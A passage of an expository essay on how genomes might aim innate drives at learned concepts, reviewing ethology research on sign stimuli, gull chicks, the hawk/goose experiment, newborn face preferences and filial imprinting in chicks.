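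An inherited circuit could become linked to the right neurons without a search that inspects them one by one. Suppose the circuit receives weak connections from a whole region of cortex, and each connection grows stronger whenever it is active at the same time as an innate signal. The connections from the right neurons will tend to become the strongest. The genome then only has to specify the region, which the scans of blind people suggest it may be able to do. In a related proposal, called proxy matching, a simple inherited detector trains a learned one that gradually takes over from it.

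Anyone proposing a scheme of this sort still has to specify the innate signal. Turner wrote that he got stuck whenever he tried to think of one for "someone is cheating me". He was not impressed by imprinting, in which young birds learn to follow whatever they see at the right age, because it starts from things the bird can see directly. Other readers suggested simple signals for family. An inherited circuit could store the face a baby sees most often, or the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid, the liquid that surrounds a baby in the womb. Turner had no doubt that a genome could do this, but he didn't think the circuit would locate the concept of family, because it would attach feelings to certain individuals, who might be adoptive parents. By the same standard, a circuit that responds to admiring faces would not have located the concept of rank, even if it led people to spend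 their lives pursuing rank.

### Meaning that comes from the body

Living things pursued goals long before any of them had a cortex. Even organisms with no neurons find food and avoid danger, using chemical control systems that keep certain conditions within limits. Another commenter thought Turner had overlooked how evolution could build on these older systems when it added the cortex. The older systems already represented hunger and alarm, and could pass these on to the cortex through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, so evolution didn't have to locate "food" or "danger" among learned concepts.

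According to this reply, concepts become linked to the older systems because the cortex learns to predict what the body will do. Barrett and Simmons (2015) describe a theory of perception in which the brain uses past experience to predict signals before they arrive, and these predictions spread across the cortex and alter how neurons fire. If the cortex also predicts signals from the body, a concept such as "man with a knife" will come to include a prediction of a pounding heart. The commenter invited readers to try this by thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing how their body reacts.

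The connections this account needs do exist. Berntson and Khalsa (2021), in *Neural Circuits of Interoception*, report that cortical systems play an extensive role in recognising the body's internal states, and that pathways running back down help regulate those states. Neurons that control hunger and thirst are also less tied to the body's present condition than researchers used to think, because they use cues from the outside world to anticipate changes in the body. So information about the world can reach innate circuits, and signals from those circuits can reach the cortex.

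Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this. But he doubted that anyone knew it to be true of abstract concepts, and asked for evidence. He also couldn't see how bodily signals made it any easier to build in love for one's family, which the commenter had listed alongside sex as something the genome could point to relatively easily.

The reply is convincing about hunger, which starts from a state of the body, but less so about praise. Someone who reads a compliment on a forum may feel pleasure, and after enough compliments the cortex will predict that pleasure. But something had to produce the pleasure the first few times, and a compliment can't change blood chemistry until some circuit has recognised it. Losing a fight is a better starting point because it hurts. A child who has lost several fights could learn to predict pain around stronger children without an innate concept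 of rank. But the reply doesn't explain how this would lead to pleasure in a stranger's admiration.

### A coarse set of inborn concepts

One could also answer Turner by denying that the world model starts out empty. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the genome builds in a rough model of the world, with just enough detail to define what the rewards depend on. For humans, this model might include "other people". Learning would add detail to the model but never replace it.

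The original proposal uses a mathematical framework for agents that see only part of their surroundings and are deeply uncertain about the rest. A simplified version is enough to show how it works. Let *X* be the small set of situations that the inborn model can distinguish, such as "alone" and "with another person". Let *W* be the much larger set that an adult can distinguish, such as "with my boss, who is annoyed about the invoice". Each situation in *W* is a more detailed version of exactly one situation in *X*, and the function *π* gives the coarse version of each detailed one. The reward is then

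*r* = *R*(*π*(*w*)),

where *R* is a rule that the genome can specify, because it applies only to the coarse situations. The reward can depend on whether another person is present in any situation that the adult ever learns to recognise. It can't depend on the invoice, since the inborn model puts all meetings with an annoyed boss into the same category whatever they are about.

On this proposal, a built-in drive for rank needs an inborn category something like "this person defers to me". That isn't absurd, since many social animals have to keep track of who gives way to whom. An inborn category for wealth looks much less likely, and a drive for wealth would have to get its reward from some other category that is inborn. The brain areas for faces, bodies and places are perhaps the best evidence that the brain has any inborn categories, because they form in similar locations in people with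 very different experience. But they are weak evidence for this proposal, because the monkeys that never saw a face had no face areas, and an inborn category should be there from the start.

A defender of Turner's position replied that many learning systems will arrive at the right way to model the world without inheriting it, if it is simple enough. Practically all children learn that other people exist, and they would do so whether the genome supplied the idea or only a brain good at noticing it. However, a reward can't depend on *π* unless an inherited process tracks which learned situations count as "with another person".

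### Whether a gene could change one motive alone

The participant who proposed the inborn model also complained that "directly specified" was too vague to test, and suggested measuring influence instead. Let *g* be a person's genome and *e* their environment. Development turns the two into a brain, *b* = *f*(*g*, *e*), and *h*(*b*) is some property of that brain, such as how badly the person wants to be admired. We can ask how well *g* predicts *h*(*b*) compared with *e*, or whether it is easier to change *h*(*b*) by altering the genome or the environment. Twin studies address a version of this question and show that differences in people's values are partly heritable. But Turner pointed out that this doesn't identify the mechanism, since mathematical ability is also heritable and hardly anyone thinks the genome contains a circuit for algebra.

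Another commenter proposed a test of how finely the genome can control a motive. Suppose researchers found a genetic variant whose only noticeable effect, short of scanning the brain, was to change how its carriers think about seeking power. That would suggest the genome can influence a motive this specific, however indirectly, and would count against Turner's claim that most such thoughts are beyond its reach. Pope answered that he and Turner already accepted that genes can make people more or less inclined to seek power. They wanted to know how genes do it, because only the mechanism would help someone design an AI.

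The commenter expected the hard part to be showing that the variant did nothing else, and there is good reason to agree, since most variants affect several traits. Nautilus' *Gene Editing Must Reckon with the Unforeseen* explains that in psychosis, a variant's effects may also depend on which other variants a person carries, and no single variant contributes much to the risk. If ambition is similar, researchers could search for a long time without finding a variant that affects only ambition, and they would learn little from that failure about whether the brain contains an inherited detector for rank.

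A positive result could also mislead researchers. A variant that made people slightly more sensitive to smiles might show up only as a stronger wish for approval, even though the circuit it altered responded only to the shape of a mouth. Researchers could check this by studying carriers who have been blind from birth. These people learn what admiration is without ever seeing a smile, so if the variant strengthened their wish for approval just as much, its effect could not depend on seeing one. Researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that the variant acts through sensitivity to tone of voice or touch.

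## Innate reactions to simple cues, faces and gaze

Animals have many inherited circuits that respond to cues about as simple as the shape of a mouth. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour) in the 1930s, collected cases in which an animal reacts to one or two features of an important object and ignores the rest.

### Sign stimuli and releasing mechanisms

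In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) used the term "sign stimulus" for the feature that sets off an innate reaction. The innate releasing mechanism is whatever in the animal's nervous system detects that feature and starts the reaction. His main example was the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red underneath in spring and defend territories. When Tinbergen put models into more than 20 occupied territories, the males attacked even very crude models with red bellies much more fiercely than realistic models without red. A male that had grown up alone reacted the same way before it had ever seen another stickleback.

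A model with a red back provoked much less fighting, so the trigger is red on the underside of a body rather than red alone. Many sign stimuli are similar relations between a few parts.

Tinbergen also noticed that one object can set off several reactions through separate mechanisms. A female stickleback follows a red fish to the nest, and a few seconds later she lays her eggs because something prods the base of her tail. The same male normally provides both signals, but she doesn't need a concept of a mate to connect them. For this reason Tinbergen disliked talk of an animal's inborn "schema" of its sex partner. He thought a schema belonged to a reaction, and that the animal might have no single representation of the object.

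A wasp that hunts honeybees is an even better example. It flies from plant to plant until it sees something moving that is about the size of a bee, then hovers downwind of it. If the object smells of honeybee, the wasp seizes it. Tinbergen's wasps seized sticks that he had shaken in a tube with dead bees but did not sting the sticks, probably because stinging depends on how the prey feels to the touch. A chain of simple detectors, none of which detects a bee, produces behaviour that looks like a search for bees.

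Experience can make a releasing mechanism more selective. Tinbergen describes a male cichlid fish that grew up in isolation and courted a silvery ball, which normal males never did. But its fighting response had exactly the same triggers as theirs.

### Gull chicks and supernormal stimuli

Several sign stimuli often contribute to one reaction, and Tinbergen thought that their effects roughly add up. If *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the strengths of the stimuli, *i* is the animal's motivation at the time and *θ* is a threshold, then the animal reacts when

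*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *i* > *θ*.

He used this rule to explain why female sticklebacks still mate under red light, which hides the male's red belly. The researcher who discovered this had concluded that the red color had no function, but the male's zigzag dance and the female's motivation could have passed the threshold without it.

If a mechanism only adds up a few features, an object that exaggerates those features can set it off more strongly than the natural object does. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. The best-known example involves herring gull chicks, which peck at a red patch on their parent's yellow beak to get food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a parent's beak. Chicks don't find striped rods in their nests, so there was no selection against this mistake.

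The evidence that chicks prefer red has a more complicated history than textbooks suggest. In an early test that Tinbergen cites, two newly hatched chicks pecked 66 times at a stuffed head with the red patch and 26 times at one whose patch was painted yellow. Those 26 pecks show that the red dot isn't necessary for pecking, although Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* teaches students that it is.

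Tinbergen's famous experiment compared patches of several colours, and in his original data the chicks pecked most at black. He later attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the numbers. Carel ten Cate's history of the study, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces in a blog post, traces how successive accounts moved further from what Tinbergen did and found.

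Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran the experiment both ways with copies of the original models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the others, the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately, so it wasn't their favourite. When they showed every model equally often, the chicks preferred the red-patched one, and the order of the other models stayed the same. So Tinbergen's conclusion was right, although he had never run the experiment with equal showings that supports it.

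### The hawk and the goose

The loss of interest that spoiled Tinbergen's gull data may also explain his other famous result. In spring 1937, he and Lorenz pulled cardboard birds along a rope above hand-reared geese, ducks and turkeys. The shape seemed to matter only to the young turkeys, which gave more alarm calls when the model had a short neck. One model had its wings near one end, so it looked like a hawk when pulled in one direction and like a long-necked goose when pulled in the other. The turkeys tried to escape from the hawk and took little notice of the goose. Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that turkeys inherit a response to the outline of a bird of prey.

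Burkhardt (2008), in *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts*, recounts that in 1955 three American psychologists failed to get the effect with white leghorn chickens and declared the hypothesis untenable. Tinbergen replied that an experiment on one species can't refute a claim about another, and that domestic breeds often behave differently from their wild ancestors. The reply was fair, but it didn't answer the findings of Wolfgang Schleidt, a student of Lorenz's who repeated the experiment with turkeys. In 1961 Schleidt reported that young turkeys responded to how fast the model moved, whatever its shape.

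His explanation was selective habituation, and he supported it with tests on five turkeys raised in a room without windows. An animal habituates when it stops reacting to something that appears repeatedly and does no harm. On this account, turkeys are at first alarmed by almost anything that passes overhead at the right speed. They then get used to shapes they see often, such as geese, but not to rare ones, such as hawks. *The hawk/goose story* (Moura-Neto, Schleidt and Shalter, 2011) still treats the experiment as a model case of selective habituation.

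The correction is more useful than the original claim for explaining how a drive can be aimed at something the genome doesn't describe. The genome only has to supply a crude alarm and a rule that weakens it with repetition. Where hawks are rare and geese are common, that is enough for turkeys to grow up fearing hawks. But what a turkey fears depends on its surroundings, and one that grew up among many harmless hawks would presumably fear geese.

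Some birds seem to inherit a more specific detector. Pied flycatchers mob shrikes and owls, harassing them to drive them away, and *The functional organization of anti-predator behaviour in the pied flycatcher* rules out novelty as the reason for their strongest mobbing. The flycatchers recognize at least two kinds of shrike and several owls, but they don't mistake similar-looking harmless birds for either.

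### Lehrman's objection to the word "innate"

Daniel Lehrman, whose point about pecking chicks influenced Turner, made a broader attack on Lorenz's theory in 1953. Early ethologists called a behaviour innate if it was typical of the species, always took much the same form, and appeared fully formed in animals raised alone with no chance to practise. Their main test was the deprivation experiment, in which a researcher raises an animal without some kind of experience and sees whether the behaviour still develops.

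Lehrman argued that a deprivation experiment shows only that the missing experience isn't necessary. The isolated stickleback, for example, had never seen another stickleback, but it had plenty of other experiences and may have seen its own reflection in the glass. He also worried that once researchers call a behaviour innate, they stop asking how it develops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), people have complained since Darwin's time that theorists of instinct overlook early or subtle opportunities to learn.

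Tinbergen largely gave in. By 1963 he considered it "heuristically harmful" to describe behaviour as innate, and he accepted that the results of deprivation experiments should be stated in negative terms. Lorenz instead changed his definition of innate. He conceded in 1965 that no trait is innate in itself, and asked where the information that fits an animal to its surroundings comes from. The skin on a person's palms thickens where something rubs it, so the information comes from that person's life. Ostriches hatch with calluses where the ground will press on them, so natural selection must have supplied the information.

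Lorenz's version is good enough for deciding what a genome has contributed. A chick that prefers red before any adult has fed it has information about beaks that it didn't learn from seeing them. But this version doesn't answer Lehrman's question about development. The hawk experiment shows why that question was worth asking, because Schleidt discovered the role of habituation by looking further into why turkeys reacted to short necks.

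### Newborn babies and faces

People may also have a releasing mechanism for faces. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes, who had not yet seen a real face. They moved a simple drawing of a face, two scrambled versions of it and a blank shape in front of each baby. The babies turned their eyes and heads significantly more to follow the unscrambled face.

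Other researchers found this hard to believe and mostly ignored it until Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, repeated the study. They got the same basic result, then tried again in a different maternity hospital with babies in the first hour of life. There, both the arrangement of the features and some of their details mattered. In a third experiment, they followed the preference over the first five months and found that it declined during the second month.

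Results from still pictures shown side by side were less consistent, and several early studies found no preference. A Macmillan psychology textbook reports that a group of Italian newborns looked at a face-like pattern for nearly twice as long as at another pattern made of the same elements, and that a Canadian group averaging 53 minutes old showed the same preference. Easterbrook and colleagues (1999) found that newborns could tell face-like patterns from others but did not follow them any further than the others. In *The enduring legacy of newborns' face preference*, Valenza, Simion and colleagues (2025) count three decades of research following their 1996 study. On balance, this work shows that the preference is real, but it isn't strong enough for every method to detect.

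Lehrman's objection applies here too, because babies learn quickly. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that newborns prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, a preference they can't have inherited. A baby several hours old could also have learned what faces in general look like. That makes the studies of nine-minute-old babies especially important, along with studies of animals that researchers can keep from seeing faces at all. In *Face detection mechanisms*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) report that newly hatched chicks and tortoises with no experience of faces also prefer face-like patterns.

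### What the detector responds to

A baby could follow a drawing of a face without detecting a face if the drawing happened to suit a newborn's eyes. The most precise version of this idea treats any picture as a sum of striped wave patterns. The amplitude spectrum gives the strength of each pattern, and the phase spectrum gives the positions of the stripes. Morton, Johnson and Maurer (1990) discuss a model in which newborns' preferences depend only on the amplitude spectrum.

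This model makes a sharp prediction about a face turned upside down. Let *I*(*x*) be the brightness of the picture at point *x*, measured from its centre, and let *F*(*k*) be the strength and phase of the wave pattern *k*. Turning the picture by 180 degrees gives *I*(−*x*), whose waves are *F*(−*k*). For any real picture,

|*F*(−*k*)| = |*F*(*k*)|,

so the amplitude spectrum doesn't change at all. If only amplitude mattered, babies would have no preference between an upright face and an inverted one. But newborn babies and chicks both favour the upright pattern, so amplitude can't be the whole explanation.

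A simpler suggestion is that newborns like any pattern with more in its upper half, such as a face, which has two eyes above one mouth. *Face Processing in Early Development* explains that the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field may be more sensitive, and describes a study in which newborns preferred top-heavy patterns whether or not they resembled faces. At three months, babies showed no consistent preference for top-heavy patterns. Kobylkov and Vallortigara argue that top-heaviness is not enough, because neither chicks' behaviour nor newborn babies' brain activity shows a general preference for it.

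*Face processing in animal models* lists an oval outline and the right contrast as features that matter alongside the top-heavy arrangement, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara add left-right symmetry. They argue that a purely sensory explanation would need so many separate filters that it would hardly differ from a face detector. This seems right, but the disagreement matters fairly little for what the genome must encode, because either way the inherited part needs to respond only to a few dark blobs in a rough triangle on a lighter oval. That pattern is enough to make adults see a face in the Moon.

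Some response to faces might need even less inherited structure. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that some units in artificial networks respond selectively to faces before any training, when the connections are still random. But the random connections also determine where those units are, so they have no fixed location where an innate circuit could connect to them.

### Direct gaze

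Newborns also seem to respond to gaze direction. Farroni and colleagues (2002) found that they prefer a face whose eyes look straight at them to one whose eyes are turned aside, and *Premises of social cognition* reports that they are sensitive to the difference between a direct gaze and a faraway one. The face detector alone may explain this. The white of a human eye surrounds a dark iris, so a direct gaze places two dark spots symmetrically on a light background, which is close to the pattern the detector seems to respond to.

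The strength of the preference for direct gaze varies between babies and with age. *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* followed babies with a high risk of autism. At birth they showed no preference, spending on average 47% of their looking time on the face with direct gaze. At four months they spent 58%, and by then babies at low risk showed no such preference. The researchers thought the high-risk babies might have developed the preference late. Only some of the babies provided usable data at both ages, so the pattern needs confirmation in a larger group.

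Direct gaze may also affect what babies learn. In tests, four-month-olds who had seen a photograph of a woman later recognised her only if she had been looking straight at them in that photograph. *Cues for Early Social Skills* reports that direct gaze also affects how newborns recognise talking faces. If that is right, a cue as simple as two dark spots can influence which people a baby gets to know.

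### Lights shown before birth

Two studies report that the preference for faces appears in the womb, before anyone has seen a face. Reid and colleagues (2017) shone patterns of light at fetuses in the last third of pregnancy and watched them with ultrasound. The fetuses turned their heads more towards patterns that resembled a face, according to *At First Sight* (Ronga and colleagues, 2025, International Congress of Infant Studies). Ronga and colleagues instead tracked movements of the lens of the eye, and found that fetuses preferred the face-like pattern to its inverted version at the beginning of the last third of pregnancy. At 26 weeks, the preference was related to the size of nuclei in the thalamus, which passes signals from the senses to the cortex.

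There is reason to doubt both results. Skin and muscle scatter light, so three separate spots on the mother's abdomen might reach the fetus as one blur. A blurred triangle would still be brighter at the top or bottom, so the fetuses could have been responding to top-heaviness alone. The link with the thalamus is also hard to interpret, because fetuses with a larger thalamus may just be more mature. The second study makes it less likely that the first result was an artifact of one measuring technique, but it doesn't show what the fetuses saw.

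### A route that bypasses the cortex

The superior colliculus, the brainstem's visual area, is the obvious place to look for an inherited face detector because it already works at birth, when much of the visual cortex is still immature. In monkeys, neurons there and in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, respond more strongly to face-like patterns than to scrambled patterns or simple shapes, and they do so too quickly for the cortex to have shaped the signal. *Face processing in animal models* reports that some patients with damage to the visual cortex can still process faces to some extent.

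The monkeys' neurons responded just as strongly to inverted faces as to upright ones, although newborn babies tell the two apart. Kobylkov and Vallortigara therefore think it may be too early to call the neurons face-specific.

In babies one to four days old, scalp electrodes picked up a response to face-like patterns, and the researchers estimated that some of it came from the cortex. But scalp electrodes locate a source only approximately, and the cortex could have been passing on a signal that began in the brainstem.

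Kobylkov, Vallortigara and their colleagues made more direct measurements by recording from individual neurons in young chicks that had never seen a face. The neurons were in the caudolateral nidopallium, a region at the back of the forebrain. Some of them responded strongly to a schematic face and much less to one that was inverted or asymmetrical. This is probably the best evidence that a brain can have neurons selective for the arrangement of a face before it has seen one.

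The source of the selectivity is less clear. The forebrain neurons' activity distinguished faces very soon after the picture appeared, which suggests that an earlier stage detects them. Kobylkov and Vallortigara consider the amygdala a promising candidate. A detector in the brainstem would fit Byrnes's view of the brain better, since he thinks the amygdala, like the cortex, learns from scratch. If researchers traced the detector to the amygdala, he would have to make an exception or propose a separate inherited circuit that supplies it.

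An inherited detector could also help to explain the results of the monkey study in which carers wore welding masks. Monkeys that grew up normally looked at faces before their brains had any face areas, so something else must have drawn them to faces. The monkeys with masked carers never saw faces and later showed no interest in them. The researchers who raised them took this as evidence against an innate preference, but Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that such long deprivation may have disrupted normal development. Testing the monkeys within hours of birth would have distinguished between these explanations.

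### How a crude detector can help to build a good concept

Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, proposed that people recognise faces using two mechanisms. CONSPEC is an inherited detector with some information about how the parts of a face are arranged, and it makes newborns look at faces. CONLERN is a system that learns what members of one's own species look like. It doesn't affect where a baby looks until about two months, which is roughly when the newborn preference for simple face patterns fades. By five months, babies prefer moving faces with more detail.

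The detector can be crude because it only has to change what the learning system sees. Suppose a face is in view along with nine other objects. A baby with no preference would spend a tenth of the time looking at the face. If the detector makes the face as attractive as all the other objects together, the baby spends half the time looking at it, and the cortex gets five times as much practice with faces. It matters little if the detector sometimes picks out an electrical socket. Real faces move, talk and share many details, so the cortex can learn from them what a schematic drawing leaves out.

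Researchers disagree about whether the detector stays active after early life. In the original theory, it works only in early life, and the learned system then replaces it. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a newer version in which a detector below the cortex, tuned to coarse patterns, stays active throughout life. Adults still see faces in clouds, as we would expect if the detector stayed active, but nobody has shown directly that the same neurons are responsible.

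The theory illustrates how the genome can help produce a concept it doesn't contain. The inherited template ensures that practically every brain with working eyes will learn about faces, and the learned concept can be much richer than the template. But the theory doesn't explain how the concept becomes rewarding. CONSPEC selects what the cortex will learn from, and the theory includes no way for an innate circuit to identify the cortical neurons that have come to represent a face. A chick that follows its mother needs an additional mechanism, because it has to attach its behaviour to the particular object it has learned about.

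### Why rank and wealth are different

None of these detectors responds to rank itself. The closest cue in Tinbergen's experiments is a stickleback's threat posture, nearly upright with its head down. A model in this position intimidated other males more than a horizontal one did. Tinbergen also put a captured male back into its territory in a glass tube. Its neighbour was much more intimidated when the tube was wide enough for the captive to threaten than when it was too narrow.

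An animal with a detector for this posture will often give way to stronger rivals, so it will behave somewhat as though it recognised rank. But the detector responds equally to a weak fish and to a painted model in the same position. Rank among people depends on who has deferred to whom and on what everyone else thinks of them. You can't get that information from one glance at a person, so a detector for human rank would need access to something the brain has learned.

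Human gaze has a similar limitation as a cue to admiration, because people look straight at someone they admire but also at someone they are about to hit. *Origins of Knowledge* reports that newly hatched chicks approach two eye-like spots when these form part of a face-like pattern, but that eye-like shapes can also make chickens freeze as they do in front of a predator. A circuit that rewarded direct gaze without using any other information would also reward being stared at by an enemy.

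A sign stimulus for wealth is hard even to suggest, because rich people have owned cattle, land, shells and shares, which have no shape, colour or movement in common.

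## Filial imprinting

Like wealth, the mother that a gosling needs to follow has no fixed appearance. Different goslings have different mothers, so a genome can't describe the particular goose. Goslings become attached to her soon after hatching through a kind of learning called filial imprinting. Bolhuis (1991), in *Mechanisms of avian imprinting*, defines this as a process that restricts a young animal's social behaviour to one object or class of objects. An imprinted chick or duckling snuggles up to its object and twitters softly, calls shrilly when the object disappears, and avoids unfamiliar objects. Sexual imprinting, which affects the later choice of a mate, is a different process.

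Douglas Spalding was the first to describe imprinting, but Lorenz made it famous, according to *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*. Lorenz thought it was unlike other learning because it needed no reward such as food, happened only in a short period after hatching, and could never be undone. The claim about reward has held up fairly well, but the other two have not.

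He also noticed that imprinting isn't a fixed reaction. Newly hatched curlews would not follow their human keeper, but greylag goslings would. A curlew seems to hatch with a detector for the right kind of companion, much as a stickleback has one for a red belly. A gosling also inherits the tendency to follow, but what it follows depends on what it sees.

In ordinary conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral cue, such as a bell, goes with something it already values, such as food. Chicks, however, become attached to coloured boxes that never feed or warm them. One theory is that movement takes the place of food. Ducklings at first gave distress calls beside a still object but not beside a moving one, and after enough time with the moving object they stayed calm even when it stopped. But birds also imprint on objects that never move. Bolhuis reports that seeing a conspicuous object can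 itself be a reward. If so, imprinting may be a form of conditioning, but some of the usual tests of conditioning are impossible because a chick can't see the cue without also getting the reward.

### An inborn preference for a stuffed hen

Gabriel Horn and his colleagues discovered that imprinting has two parts while studying the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), a region of the chick's forebrain. Chicks that lose this region on both sides of the brain before training don't imprint on a coloured box or cylinder. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, reports that the same damage only partly removed preferences for a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the ancestor of the domestic chicken. Something besides learning seemed to draw chicks to the fowl.

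Horn's group hatched chicks in the dark and, when they were about a day old, put them in running wheels for two one-hour periods, still in darkness. The researchers later offered the chicks a choice between a rotating stuffed fowl and a rotating red box. Two hours after the time in the wheels, the chicks had no significant preference. At 24 hours they preferred the fowl, although they had never seen either object. Chicks already trained with the red box also shifted towards the fowl over that day, and the gap between them and untrained chicks stayed about the same. So the inborn and learned preferences seem to add together.

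The inborn preference doesn't appear in chicks that sit undisturbed in a dark incubator. Handling them brings it out, even if they see nothing. The preference therefore depends on some kind of experience, though not experience of hens, which fits Lehrman's warning about deprivation experiments.

Mark Johnson and Horn then tested which features of the fowl mattered. Chicks preferred an intact fowl to a box covered in small pieces of its skin. They showed no preference between an intact fowl and one with its head, wings and legs in the wrong places, or between an intact fowl and an alternative with only a head and neck. They liked a stuffed duck, and even a stuffed polecat, a predator, as much as the fowl. Johnson and Horn concluded that the head and neck attract chicks. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* objects that this evidence was mostly indirect or negative,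 since a failure to prefer one object over another doesn't show what makes both attractive. Later experiments found that the arrangement of the eyes and mouth is important, which fits the evidence on face-like patterns.

The inborn preference depends on a different part of the brain from the learning. Johnson and Horn found that chicks without an IMM still developed the preference for the fowl. These chicks could also learn a task in which the reward was a view of the imprinting object, so the sight of the object was rewarding even though they couldn't form a lasting attachment to it. Johnson and Horn also trained chicks with one of two stuffed hens. Normal chicks and chicks with damage to a different visual area later preferred the hen they knew, but chicks without an IMM showed no significant preference. Testosterone affected the inborn preference. An injection soon after hatching strengthened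 the preference of chicks trained with the fowl but made no difference to chicks trained with the box.

### Things that move as if alive

Giorgio Vallortigara, Orsola Rosa-Salva and their colleagues have studied many other preferences in chicks with no visual experience. *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* describes an experiment in which chicks saw two films of a red ball crossing a screen. The ball kept a constant speed in one film, while in the other it suddenly sped up a third of the way across and slowed down again after two thirds. The chicks preferred the ball that changed speed. Chicks also prefer objects that start moving by themselves, and they prefer a few dots that move like the joints of a walking animal to dots that don't move like an animal. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that chicks' preference for face-like patterns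 extends to human faces, which two-day-old chicks preferred to scrambled pictures with matching colours.

All of these features are proxies for being alive. As *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* explains, a leaf moves because the wind or gravity moves it, while an animal that sets off, turns or climbs needs its own source of energy. Chicks also prefer objects that move upwards, according to *A spontaneous gravity prior*. But *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues, 2023) did not find a preference for another plausible sign of life, keeping the body facing the same way.

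The usual explanation is that inborn preferences steer a chick towards a living animal, typically its mother, and the chick then learns what that animal looks like through imprinting. This idea inspired Morton and Johnson's theory of how babies learn about faces. McCabe is more cautious about the movement cues, because researchers haven't established how far these cues lead to attachment. A chick may also approach a moving object to eat it.

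### Recording one object

Imprinting on a striking object can be quick. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes experiments with a rotating red box and a rotating blue cylinder, both lit from inside. Fifteen minutes with one of them gave chicks a preference for it that lasted at least two days. An hour of training didn't make the preference stronger at first, but it made it more durable. When chicks spent half an hour with the other object the next day, the preference weakened in those trained for 15 minutes but not in those trained for an hour.

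Learning to recognise an individual takes longer. Chicks needed four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl before they could tell it from another with similar plumage. Part of the difficulty is that a hen looks different from the front and the side. A brief preference for novelty may help, since it could lead a chick to look at its mother from several angles. After 15 minutes with a coloured object, chicks pressed a pedal to see a new colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. When researchers quickly alternated two views of a model hen, chicks were later slower to learn to tell the views apart, as though they had come to treat both views as the same object.

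The day after training, more places in the IMM respond to the familiar object than in untrained chicks. But the neurons involved are unstable. The number that respond rises after training, falls, and then rises to about three times its original level. Sleep affects how strongly chicks prefer the familiar object. A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means that a chick approaches only the familiar object. Chicks that could rest between 5 and 11 hours after training began scored 85 on average. Those that the researchers disturbed during those hours and allowed to rest afterwards scored 56.

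Chicks also differ in how well they learn from the same training. McCabe discusses a 2025 preprint that links certain RNA molecules that don't code for proteins to both imprinting and how well a chick is prepared to learn. The preprint measured the capacity to learn, so its results don't identify what makes a chick imprint on one object rather than another.

In an experiment especially relevant to neural addresses, researchers used electrodes to stimulate the IMM of chicks for a total of five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 bursts of pulses per second. They then put each chick between two lights flashing at these rates. The chicks approached the light that matched their stimulation. Stimulating two other visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect.

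These chicks had never seen the flashing light that later attracted them, but its rhythm had occurred in the right part of their brains. This suggests that a genome could aim a drive at a pattern it doesn't specify, as long as it specifies the region where the pattern will occur. However, by the day after training, the memory normally no longer depends on the IMM alone, and nobody knows where else the brain stores it.

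### When imprinting is possible

Early accounts described a narrow critical period for imprinting. Eckhard Hess reported in 1959 that ducklings responded most readily to an object about 15 hours after hatching and hardly at all by 30 hours. But when other researchers used an object that also made sounds, chicks began to follow it as late as ten days after hatching. Most researchers now prefer the term "sensitive period", which means that learning is easier at some ages but not impossible at others.

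The thyroid hormone T3 helps start this period. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* explains that T3 in the chick's brain peaks just before hatching and that training brings in more of it from the blood. Chicks don't imprint if this inflow is blocked, and blocking the hormone's production shortly before hatching also interferes with imprinting. Chicks raised in the dark have normally lost the ability to imprint by the fourth day, but an injection of T3 can restore it. However, McCabe reports that extra thyroid hormone can't extend the period beyond about ten days.

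T3 also affects the inborn preferences. In *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018) trained chicks with a rotating red toy and then showed them dots moving like a walking chick. The training strengthens the preference for lifelike motion, even though the toy doesn't move like an animal, and T3 makes chicks more susceptible to this effect. So the learned and inborn parts of imprinting interact, although they depend on different brain regions.

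The period seems to end largely because of imprinting itself. A chick that has become attached to one object avoids others, so it has little chance to learn about them. If researchers keep it with a new object for long enough, its preference can change. In one study, chicks lived with a coloured ball for three days and preferred it to a ball of another colour. After three days with the second ball, they preferred that one. But when other researchers repeated the procedure and then isolated the chicks for three days, the original preference came back.

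Patrick Bateson explained such results with two systems. One recognises objects and can learn many new ones. The other controls the bird's behaviour, and only a few objects can be connected to it at a time. A new object can take over a connection without erasing the memory of the old one. On this account, the link between a learned pattern and the chick's approach circuits becomes hard to change.

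A natural target also makes the attachment more stable. Chicks that had spent two days with a toy windmill could later imprint on a moving cup, but chicks that had spent two days with a live hen could not. Both the learned preference and the inborn one favor the hen. But when a different researcher replaced one live hen with another, the chicks' preference changed.

### Raising chicks in virtual worlds

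Justin Wood and his colleagues control everything chicks see to study what they learn. The chicks live in chambers where the only object is virtual, and computers record their behaviour around the clock for up to two weeks. In three experiments in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks learned to recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects, though a human adult would easily recognise the drawings.

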